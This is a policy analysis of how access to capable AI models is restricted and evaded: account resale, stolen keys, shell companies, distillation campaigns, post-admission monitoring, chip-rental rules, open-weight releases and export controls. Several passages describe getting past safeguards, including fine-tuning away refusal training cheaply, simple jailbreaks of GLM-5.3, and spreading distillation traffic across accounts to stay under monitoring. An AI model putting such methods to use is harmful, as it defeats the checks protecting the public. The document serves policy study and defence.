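There is some official evidence that attackers use such services. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks using AI. According to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the attackers combined automated tools developed by security testers with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (an API lets programs send requests to a model). Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that none of the weaknesses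 the attackers exploited were new.

Neither account gives a breakdown between open models and resold access. The split matters because shutting down every reseller would achieve little if most attackers already used open models or could easily switch to them.

Resold accounts tend to behave alike. They may share a payment method, send similar requests, or start and stop at the same times. Anthropic looks for these signs and tries to trace the accounts to one organisation so that it can close them together. It also requires proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or seem to operate from a country it does not serve, and bans those that fail. This spares most users the check, but resellers adapt. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

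### Shared and stolen accounts

In a joint advisory of September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused Chinese AI companies of buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. Thieves also take over accounts. Anthropic (2026) says in its threat report of the same month that resellers often use stolen API keys, the codes that programs send instead of a password. The owner may have to pay for the thief's requests and may lose the account when the provider responds to the misuse.

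Neither publication gives the number of shared or stolen accounts. A provider may notice when an account is active in two distant cities at once, or when its use suddenly shifts from accounting questions to network attacks.

OpenAI requires a hardware key for trusted cyber access, but the owner can still log in and hand the laptop to a colleague. The hardware key also does not protect API keys, which programs use with nobody present. A list of approved network addresses, which OpenAI requires by default for GPT-6 Cyber, protects API keys better because a stolen key does not work from any other address.

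Limits on the number of users can encourage people to share accounts. Anthropic's Red Team tier allows 75 people, so a team of 90 has a reason to share. This may do little harm under a licensing system, since the extra 15 would probably have passed the check. But if access is restricted by nationality, an American who lends her login to an Indian colleague during an emergency may put her employer in breach of export law.

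### Companies with a hidden owner

A shell company is a real legal entity, so it can pass an identity check with genuine papers. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, set up such a company to resell access to US models. The company discloses no link to MiniMax and offers only models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect the exchanges between the reseller's customers and these models for training.

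The product range is useful but weak evidence, since a reseller might leave out Chinese models because its customers can already get them. Anthropic does not explain how it traced the ownership. A single case also gives little indication of how common such companies are.

The people hidden behind an account can also be the account holder's own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI secretly forwarded some of its users' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own Kimi models. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a person whom hundreds of cameras had followed around Chengdu. Anthropic accuses another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, of the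 same practice, and says the forwarded requests included some from a person working with data from a Russian defence agency.

If Anthropic is right, people whom almost any government would want to exclude used an American model without trying to, and probably without knowing it. Asking users their nationality would not have caught them, because they never dealt with Anthropic.

A provider can ask business customers who ultimately owns them, forbid resale, and inspect how their products use the model. Anthropic's ownership rule gives it grounds to close the account of a customer with a Chinese parent company, but Anthropic must first find out that the parent exists. Such investigations take skilled staff, so providers will probably reserve them for customers who buy in bulk.

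### Distillation into another model

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic objects to competitors covertly distilling Claude. In February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges. By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies of new campaigns and published totals for five of them.

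| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one campaign |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

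The September total for Alibaba is about five times the June figure. The periods differ, so the increase could reflect more traffic, better detection or both.

A limit on each account would not have stopped all of this. Each account sent only five or six requests a day on average during the ten days when Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests, which is fewer than many ordinary users send. Zhipu's 273 accounts each sent about 280 requests a day in one part of its campaign. A cap of 100 a day would have slowed Zhipu but not Moonshot, and it would have annoyed many honest programmers.

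A single request also reveals little. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which anyone might send. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all on a narrow skill useful for training. Anthropic has built classifiers to find such patterns. It also shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, so that copied answers are less useful to a competitor.

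#### How reliable the accusations are

Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors, and neither its February post nor its September report includes a response from the companies it accuses. It says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses and other technical data, in some cases to named researchers or senior staff, but it has not published the data. The US agencies' advisory gives some support, as it names five of the same seven companies, adds StepFun, and says that the Chinese government was probably aware. The agencies may have relied partly on what US developers told them, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

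People also disagree about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins (Fortune, 2026). Using fake identities or stolen cards is clearly fraud, but training a model on answers that a customer has paid for is mainly a breach of the provider's terms. Whether such training should also count as a national security matter depends on what the copied model can do.

#### What it means for restricted capabilities

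All seven companies targeted models that were already on general sale, so their campaigns show that companies can evade Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers, but not that they can get into its vetted programmes. Anthropic says it has seen no attempt to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview.

Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills. According to Anthropic, Fable's cybersecurity safeguards interfered so much that Zhipu's staff gave up and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's best model, which they considered easier targets. This is the best evidence that safeguards can protect a particular capability from copying. It also suggests that one company's strict safeguards may lead a determined competitor to copy another company's model instead.

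Anthropic also found in its own research that a model distilled from a frontier model could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. Anthropic gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. If it is large, blocking dangerous answers would protect restricted capabilities well against an ordinary criminal but poorly against a company that can train its own models.

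Partial blocking may not be enough either. Anthropic says that distillation can bring large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If it had blocked nine in ten of Alibaba's exchanges, about 15 million would still have got through, nearly as many as in the three February campaigns combined. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can win this contest. He is probably right if winning means preventing distillation altogether, but a provider can still make copying slower and more expensive, and the copy less faithful.

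### Monitoring after admission

A vetted user has told the provider what she wants the model for, so the provider can compare her requests with that purpose. If the security tester in London said she would test her own bank's systems, several patterns might raise doubts, though each could have an innocent explanation.

| What the provider notices | Possible misuse | Possible innocent explanation |
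|---|---|---|
| Requests about another company's network | An attack without permission | Her bank has just bought the company |
| Activity at all hours | Resale or a shared login | She left an AI agent running overnight |
| Connections from a new country | A stolen account | A business trip |
| Thousands of nearly identical requests | Distillation | An automated test of the bank's software |

For most of these signs, a sensible provider would ask her for an explanation or a new identity check before suspending her. An attack that seems to be under way justifies immediate suspension, even though this may occasionally cut off a defender during an emergency.

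Retained logs let investigators see what a user asked before anyone suspected her. Anthropic keeps logs for its Mythos models for 30 days by default, so if a company discovers a break-in after six weeks, the relevant logs may be gone unless Anthropic had already flagged the requests.

Legal liability also deters misuse, but mainly by people who gave their real identities. A provider can sue a vetted bank that breaks its contract, or give the police the name of an employee who attacked somebody. It has nobody to sue if the account was opened with a fake name and a stolen card.

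#### What monitoring misses

Providers cannot always detect misuse from the requests they receive. Anthropic found a network of fraudulent dating apps in which Claude played invented people, about three for every real person, and sent roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-playing or companionship app, and no single exchange revealed that the operators were deceiving users for money. The operators had got access through resellers and used other companies' models for pictures and short replies, so each provider saw only part of the operation.

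Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, points out that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose others to avoid being watched. Anthropic's reports therefore probably understate what the most capable attackers do. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the full version of Anthropic's September report, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Apart from one case of distillation, none involved Fable or the Mythos models. Vetting and safeguards may explain this, but attackers may also have used other companies' models. Fable had been on sale for only about two months of that period, and the report presents selected cases, not a count of all misuse.

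#### Privacy and customers who refuse retention

Anthropic's report also shows how much a provider can see. Its investigators could describe the camera footage from Chengdu, and they found working passwords for a Russian government database. They could also read the data of more sympathetic users, such as a hospital's list of unrepaired flaws. Requests that DeepSeek and Xiaomi forwarded contained the names and email addresses of hundreds of people, many of whom had presumably never heard of the arrangement.

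Some customers will accept a restricted model only if the provider keeps none of their text. The provider can still run classifiers while the model is answering, and record when and from where requests arrive. That is often enough to detect resale, but not to determine months later whether a tester attacked a system without permission.

The customer could keep the full records itself, an option Anthropic is building. This protects honest customers well. A dishonest customer could delete or alter the records, so for the most dangerous capabilities an independent company should hold a sealed copy that nobody opens without good reason. For ordinary defensive work, it seems reasonable to let customers refuse retention altogether.

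### The US rule on rented chips

The US chip rule of 19 November 2026 addresses a similar loophole, through which Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that this was legal because BIS did not treat remote computing power as an export.

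Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China or another listed country, or to one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. This covers a Singaporean company with a Chinese parent but not a Chinese engineer who works for a Japanese company.

Computing power counts as significant above a "total processing performance" of 12 million, which is calculated by multiplying each chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with and adding up the results. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. A small business needs far fewer than that, though clusters that train frontier models are much larger. Morrison Foerster notes that the limit applies to linked data centres as a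 group, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's work between two connected buildings.

Data centre operators must find out where each large customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. The rule, as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, requires "robust due diligence", including on direct or indirect ownership or control. Operators must also keep checking, because the rule covers later changes of use. An operator that bought chips for Japanese customers needs a licence if it later rents enough of them to a Chinese-owned company. Operators that already provided such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

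The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. It singles out the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites as subjects for public comment, which is open until 19 January. BIS's wording seems to let a Chinese company rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, much as distillers already spread their requests over several providers.

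### Would a parent-company test suit AI models?

Under a rule based on a business customer's ultimate parent company, the provider does not have to check the nationality of the customer's staff. The chip rule also has the advantage over the June order of depending on what the seller knows. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when someone deliberately avoids the facts. A provider under such a rule would be at fault for ignoring signs that a customer had a Chinese owner, but not simply for failing to recognise a foreigner.

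A threshold could work against distillation too, because copying a model takes many exchanges. A provider might ask for proof of ownership only from customers who send more than, say, 100,000 requests a month. It would have to count requests from linked accounts together, as the chip rule does with linked data centres. Otherwise each account in a network like Moonshot's would stay far below the limit.

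The threshold makes much less sense for hacking or biology. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for weeks, whereas an attacker may need only one good answer. A small criminal group would stay under any limit that ordinary businesses could tolerate, and it has no parent company to check. Even for large customers, the test would have missed the shell company Anthropic describes until somebody uncovered its owner.

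A similar licence for models would also be legally difficult. The chip rule's licence applies to hardware that somebody moves, so BIS did not have to decide that remote use is an export. When a foreigner uses a model hosted in the United States, the weights do not move. The same rule deleted the unenforced entry for model weights from the US control list, so BIS has less of a basis for licensing models than it had in June.

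A parent-company test would therefore suit bulk business access to general models, where the main danger is that a competitor copies them. For the capabilities that most worry governments, it could supplement vetting users and monitoring their requests, but not replace either.

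## Models that anyone can download

When someone runs an open-weight model on her own machines, no provider can ask for her passport or licence. Once she has downloaded the files, no account or log connects her to the developer. A legislature could make it a crime to hold the files without a licence, but police would have to find them to enforce the law, and a copy on an encrypted disk looks like any other encrypted data.

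Developers' licence terms do little to restrict who uses these models. Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 under a licence that permits use, modification and redistribution. According to TechInformed, some businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, but internal use does not require one. A criminal group that ran Kimi K3 for its own attacks would therefore not need an agreement.

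Users can also remove the safeguards. A hosted model's classifiers are separate programs on the provider's servers, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without them. The remaining safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. This training works by changing the weights, so anyone who has them can undo it by training the model a little further on examples of compliance. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing power. They kept the cost down by training a small set of additional numbers and leaving the original weights unchanged. Llama 2 is small by current standards, but removing refusals should remain far cheaper than building a model, because the model already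 has the skills.

Attackers may not even need to retrain a model to get past its safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in August. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, but government testers have reported similar weaknesses in other Chinese models. CAISI, the US testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 helped with exploit development, and noted that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent even safeguards that resist clever prompts.

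Toh and Jain conclude that a safety test of the original release provides little information about altered copies. A government that tests a model before publication can learn how capable it is, but not how it will behave after an attacker retrains it.

### How far free models trail on hacking

The gap between open-weight and hosted models is usually measured as a lag, the time since a hosted model first reached the same score. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the British government's AI Security Institute, put the lag at four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, from exercises for novices to work that normally takes ten years' experience, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched hosted models four months older. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it got about as far as a hosted model nearly seven months older. The institute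 had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but clearly trailed the best US models in the same simulated attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, although the simulated network had no active defenders.

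Scores on ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome, show how quickly the position can change. The two institutes supplied the scores below for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) gives those for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Zhipu reported the other two, according to Reuters (Baptista and Chen). Because the scores come from different sources, the comparison between groups is only approximate.

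| Model | Who can use it | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, by download | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone, by download | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards | 40.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | Anyone, by download | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Vetted organisations | 57.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Vetted organisations | 78.0% |

Zhipu more than doubled its score between June and August. Anthropic's own exploit tests support the result for GLM-5.3, placing it close to Mythos Preview (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*). Anyone could therefore download a similar model less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

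Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a cybersecurity index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160 in October, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 from March, and 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, both from April. They estimate the lag at six to seven months and advise caution about models that have been run on only a few tests. Their figure is higher partly because they count back from October, when GLM-5.3 had been available for almost two months, and a lag measured this way keeps growing until someone publishes a better open model.

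Hacking ability can also rise suddenly. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend when it appeared. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview, but it still trailed the newest hosted models, the best of which had reached 171 on the cybersecurity index by October.

Open models are closer to hosted ones on general ability. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January. Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model overall, had reached a level that a hosted model first achieved 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Estimates depend on the tests used, and in May CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

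General scores are a poor guide to hacking ability, however. Moonshot deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before publishing the model, so it may trail GLM-5.3 at hacking even if it leads on most other subjects.

### Biology

The cybersecurity figures do not apply to biology, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than US models. This finding shows how readily GLM-5.2 answers such questions, but it is weak evidence of its knowledge of biology.

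The virology test on which a frontier model outscored 94% of experts dates from April 2025, about twenty months ago. If downloadable models trail by less than a year in biology, as they do in general, some of them should now do about as well on that test. This inference relies on general scores, which could mislead if a Chinese or American developer had removed biological data from its training material. If it is right, restricting access to hosted models now protects only what newer models add, such as help with longer projects or better designs, and no longer protects the troubleshooting knowledge that worried people in 2025.

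Academic groups often publish specialised biological tools with their weights, so there may be no hosted model that is months ahead of the downloadable version.

### What a gate buys

Restricting access to a model denies attackers only the capabilities that the best downloadable model lacks, and only until a downloadable model catches up. Defenders have to use that time to fix the vulnerabilities the restricted model finds.

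Suppose the gated model can find 10,000 flaws that no downloadable model can find. Defenders with access repair 1,000 a month, and a downloadable equivalent arrives after six months. By then the defenders have repaired 6,000 flaws, and attackers can use the new model to look for the other 4,000. In general, the number repaired in time is the monthly repair rate multiplied by the lag in months, up to the total number of flaws.

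| Lag | 500 repairs a month | 1,000 repairs a month | 2,000 repairs a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1,500 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 6 months | 3,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| 9 months | 4,500 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Until the flaws run out, doubling the repair rate achieves as much as doubling the lag. A provider has little control over the lag, which depends on its competitors, but it can raise the repair rate by admitting more defenders. According to Mosk, firms in Project Glasswing more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, so admitting defenders can have a large effect.

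Defenders would also repair flaws if everyone had the model from the first day, so the gate does not account for all 6,000 repairs. They might even work faster, since nobody would have to wait for approval. Suppose they would repair 1,500 flaws a month. A fairer measure of the gate's effect is flaw-months of exposure, where one flaw-month is one flaw left unrepaired for one month while attackers have the model.

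Without a gate, attackers start with 10,000 flaws. Defenders take 6.7 months to repair them all, with an average of 5,000 open during that time, or about 33,300 flaw-months. With the gate, attackers start with 4,000 flaws. Defenders, who can now all use the free model, take 2.7 months to repair them, with an average of 2,000 open.

| Invented example | Flaws left when attackers get the model | Flaw-months of exposure |
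|---|---|---|
| No gate | 10,000 | about 33,300 |
| Gate, 1,000 repairs a month | 4,000 | about 5,300 |
| Strict gate, 200 repairs a month | 8,800 | about 25,800 |

The ordinary gate prevents 84% of the exposure, but the strict one prevents only 23% because it admits few defenders. A gate that admitted no defenders would delay the exposure by six months without reducing it.

Slow admission has a similar effect. An organisation that got access when Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June had about twelve weeks of access before Zhipu published GLM-5.3, while a launch partner had about twenty. If vetting takes a month, an applicant loses a sizeable part of the lead vetting is supposed to protect.

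A patch protects only the customers who install it, though the example counts every repaired flaw as harmless. Programmers also keep introducing new flaws, and a gated model can catch those before the software is released only if the programmers have access to it. Because some flaws are more dangerous than others, defenders who repair the worst ones first benefit more from a short lag than the table shows, and those who start with the easiest benefit less.

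### Where the gap misleads

Models with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly in what they let an attacker achieve. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench by partly completing many of the 41 tasks, but it never took full control of a target. The best models did so on an average of 20 tasks. An attacker who falls one step short of full control usually gains nothing, so access restrictions may be worth keeping even when downloadable models score close to the restricted ones.

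Repeated attempts narrow that gap again. Kimi K3's attack succeeded in one attempt out of ten in the simulated network. At that rate, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Defenders of a real network would notice many of the failures, but an attacker looking for flaws in a downloaded program can try as often as she likes without being noticed.

Skilled attackers also need less help from a model. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, found that Kimi K3 did useful research on flaws but did not carry it through to a proven security impact. Only an expert could take over at that point. Access restrictions therefore hinder beginners and moderately skilled organised criminals more than intelligence services. This weakens the case for a nationality test, since its supporters mostly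 worry about foreign states.

GLM-5.3 seems to need less human help. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model.

Running costs offer only a little protection. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. If each is compressed to four bits, as is common, they need 1.4 terabytes of memory, or one or two of the largest AI servers. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At four bits each, they need 160 gigabytes, or a few high-end chips. GLM-5.3 is therefore much easier to run than Kimi K3, and it is also better at hacking.

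People who do not own such machines can rent them. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, against $85 with the older Claude models it used for comparison. Those prices would deter very few criminals who expect to steal thousands of dollars.

Access restrictions may also drive honest users to foreign models. A maintainer whom OpenAI turns down can download GLM-5.3 the same day. Foreign models may also refuse fewer requests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped the government testers with exploit development and offensive operations without pushback. Price is another incentive to switch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculated in September that the best open model trailed the leading closed one by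 three points on a general index and cost 60% as much.

This partly solves the maintainer's problem, because she still gets a model that finds flaws. If she runs it on her own machines, she avoids sending data to China, which might happen if she used the developer's hosted service. The US government and American providers lose more. They cannot see what she does with the model, and her work no longer helps an American company improve its models. The United States also gives up influence over the terms of use, although those terms bind few people once the weights are public.

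### What US export law can reach

US export rules largely exclude published software and technology. Material counts as published if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on an open website is enough. An American who downloads published weights and sends them to a friend in Jakarta therefore needs no licence, even if BIS would require one had the weights not been published.

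In January 2025, BIS added model weights to its control list, in an entry it has since deleted. The entry covered only closed models, and it exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if the developer had used enough computing power to cross the threshold. The administration of the time thus wrote into law the central argument about restricting access, which is that there is no point in guarding weights that are no better than free ones.

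Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December and, under the exclusion, should not have needed an export licence to do so. By Raschka's measure, Ergo matches the general ability of Claude Fable 5, the public model that Commerce barred to foreigners in June. Ergo may not be as good at hacking, but no nationality rule now prevents anyone from having a model with that level of general ability.

The government could try to act before publication, while the weights are still subject to the regulations. A developer would then probably argue that publishing them is protected speech. American appeals courts accepted in the late 1990s and in 2000 that computer source code can be speech, but the argument is harder to make for weights because people cannot read them. Congress would have a stronger legal position than BIS, though it could still face a constitutional challenge. According to Mozilla, Washington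 debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

None of this would stop foreign developers. *Red Lines* (2026), from CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese companies that release capable open-weight models. BIS added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025, and Zhipu published GLM-5.3 nineteen months later. The listing restricts what others may supply to Zhipu but not what Zhipu gives away.

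#### Foreign availability

Export law calls this situation "foreign availability". An item has foreign availability if people in the restricted country can actually get a product of comparable quality from outside the United States, in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. Companies can claim this through a procedure in the regulations. If Commerce agrees, it should normally drop the licence requirement, although the President can keep it for national security reasons.

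Open-weight models are available in sufficient quantity because anyone can copy them, so the argument would be about whether their quality is comparable. Anthropic's retest with Kimi K2.7 in June was in effect an informal claim of foreign availability, but it covered only the flaws in one demonstration. The company would have had to show that a foreign model was comparable to Fable 5 as a whole to satisfy the procedure, which it probably could not have done in June.

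The procedure may not have applied anyway, since it covers items on the control list and Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users. Even so, the Export Control Reform Act declares that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad are generally less effective. Section 4817, the provision on emerging technologies that Lutnick also cited, directs officials to consider how far other countries have developed a technology.

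### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to restrict software that foreigners could also write. Until the end of 1996, it treated most encryption software as a munition. Mass-market products were fairly easy to export only if they used weak keys, typically 40 bits long. Netscape therefore offered a version of its web browser with strong encryption to Americans and one with weak encryption to everyone else.

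A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In August 1995, Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, took eight days to break a message encrypted with the weak version, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. Strong encryption software was also easy to find abroad. The program PGP had spread over the internet soon after its American author, Phil Zimmermann, released it in 1991. Its supporters later printed the source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages.

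By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms. American companies complained that export controls were losing them customers to these products and doing little for the government. In January 2000, the Clinton administration let companies export strong retail products to most users after a single technical review, and exempted published source code from the review if its authors notified the government.

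The controls also did lasting harm. Many websites and browsers kept support for the weak keys long after anyone needed it. In 2015, researchers demonstrated FREAK, an attack that could trick modern browsers into using these keys.

Critics of AI restrictions have some reason to cite the history of encryption controls, but two differences favour the restrictions. First, a good programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so foreign equivalents come from a few companies and arrive months later. Second, encryption mainly protects its users, so the controls left honest foreigners exposed while they worked. Withholding a hacking model also leaves foreign defenders worse off, but it keeps a weapon from foreign attackers.

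The controls still had some use for the government. They probably delayed the day when ordinary software encrypted everything by default, which made surveillance easier in the meantime. Access restrictions today can achieve a similar delay, but of months rather than years.

### China's draft controls

The best free models are mostly Chinese, so Beijing has more direct power over them than Washington. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malware with AI, and would restrict AI tools that help find security flaws. The stated reason is the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure and government systems.

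The same outlet's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. It also exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

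The Chinese approach is almost the reverse of the US order of June, in which Commerce restricted foreigners' use of hosted models but could do nothing about published weights. China would leave hosted use unrestricted but could require developers to get permission before publishing new weights. This fits the technology better, because no one can restrict access to weights once they are published, while a hosted service can block a user at any time.

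GLM-5.3 would remain available, since it is already public. The effect on its successors depends on whether officials treat a general model that is good at finding flaws as a tool for finding them. The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software raised the same difficulty. Beijing may also prefer to be lenient, because free models win Chinese companies customers and influence abroad. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

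### What remains possible

#### Delaying the weights

A developer can offer a hosted version first and publish the weights later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu announced a two-week delay for GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, vetted security partners evaluated the model in the meantime. At 1,000 repairs a month, defenders would fix fewer than 500 flaws in two weeks, so such a short delay does little unless they are ready to start on the first day. A six-month delay would help far more, but a competitor would probably publish something better before it ended.

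OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by publicly warning about open models whose hacking skills are near the state of the art. He has a commercial interest, since OpenAI sells access to hosted models. But Seger and colleagues, whose study Toh and Jain cite, had also recommended staged release and gated access for the most capable models instead of unrestricted publication.

#### Filtering the training data

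Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training material and exercises for Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general programming skills. It said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls this account unusually frank for a launch announcement. Moonshot presented the model eight days after Beijing's draft appeared, but it must have chosen the training data earlier, so the draft is unlikely to have prompted the removal.

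Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data is harder to undo than refusal training, because an attacker has to teach the model knowledge it never had instead of just stopping it from refusing. In the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of fairly small language models. The filtering did not reduce the models' unrelated abilities, and they resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a user with the right scientific papers could partly get around the filtering.

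Removing dangerous capabilities from a model should work less well for hacking than for biology, where few customers need details about dangerous viruses. As Mosk notes, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to find flaws. The ability came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, both of which ordinary customers want. A developer that keeps those strengths will probably keep some of the hacking ability too.

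#### Duties on hosting sites and cloud companies

Governments could require Hugging Face and other sites that distribute models to verify people who download certain weights, or to remove those weights. Toh and Jain envisage gated downloads for fairly capable models and no public downloads for the most capable. Identity checks on the main sites would stop casual users and leave a record of the others. But anyone who downloaded a model could still pass on a copy, and Chinese companies run their own sites.

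Requiring cloud companies to watch for attacks would cover people who rent machines to run large models, whatever their nationality, and could apply to models whose weights are already public. It would work better for Kimi K3, which few people can run at home, than for GLM-5.3. Cloud companies would also have to monitor their customers more closely, which honest customers with confidential information would resent.

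Opponents of such duties include companies and organisations that benefit from open models. Toh and Jain list Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face among the supporters of open weights. Mozilla's best examples are uses that no commercial provider would have supported, such as speech models for the Māori language and an app that diagnoses diseased cassava plants without an internet connection. These are good reasons to exempt small models. They are weaker reasons to exempt the few models that can attack a network unaided, though a hospital that cannot send patient data to a provider may also want one of those.

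#### Agreement between states

A country that restricts the release of model weights on its own mostly shifts the market to developers elsewhere. The United States and China would both have to agree to a restriction, and probably France, where Mistral is based. Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October. Toh and Jain propose an international body that would set access levels as engineers already set technical standards for the internet. But internet standards spread because everyone gains by following them, whereas a developer gains users by releasing weights when others don't.

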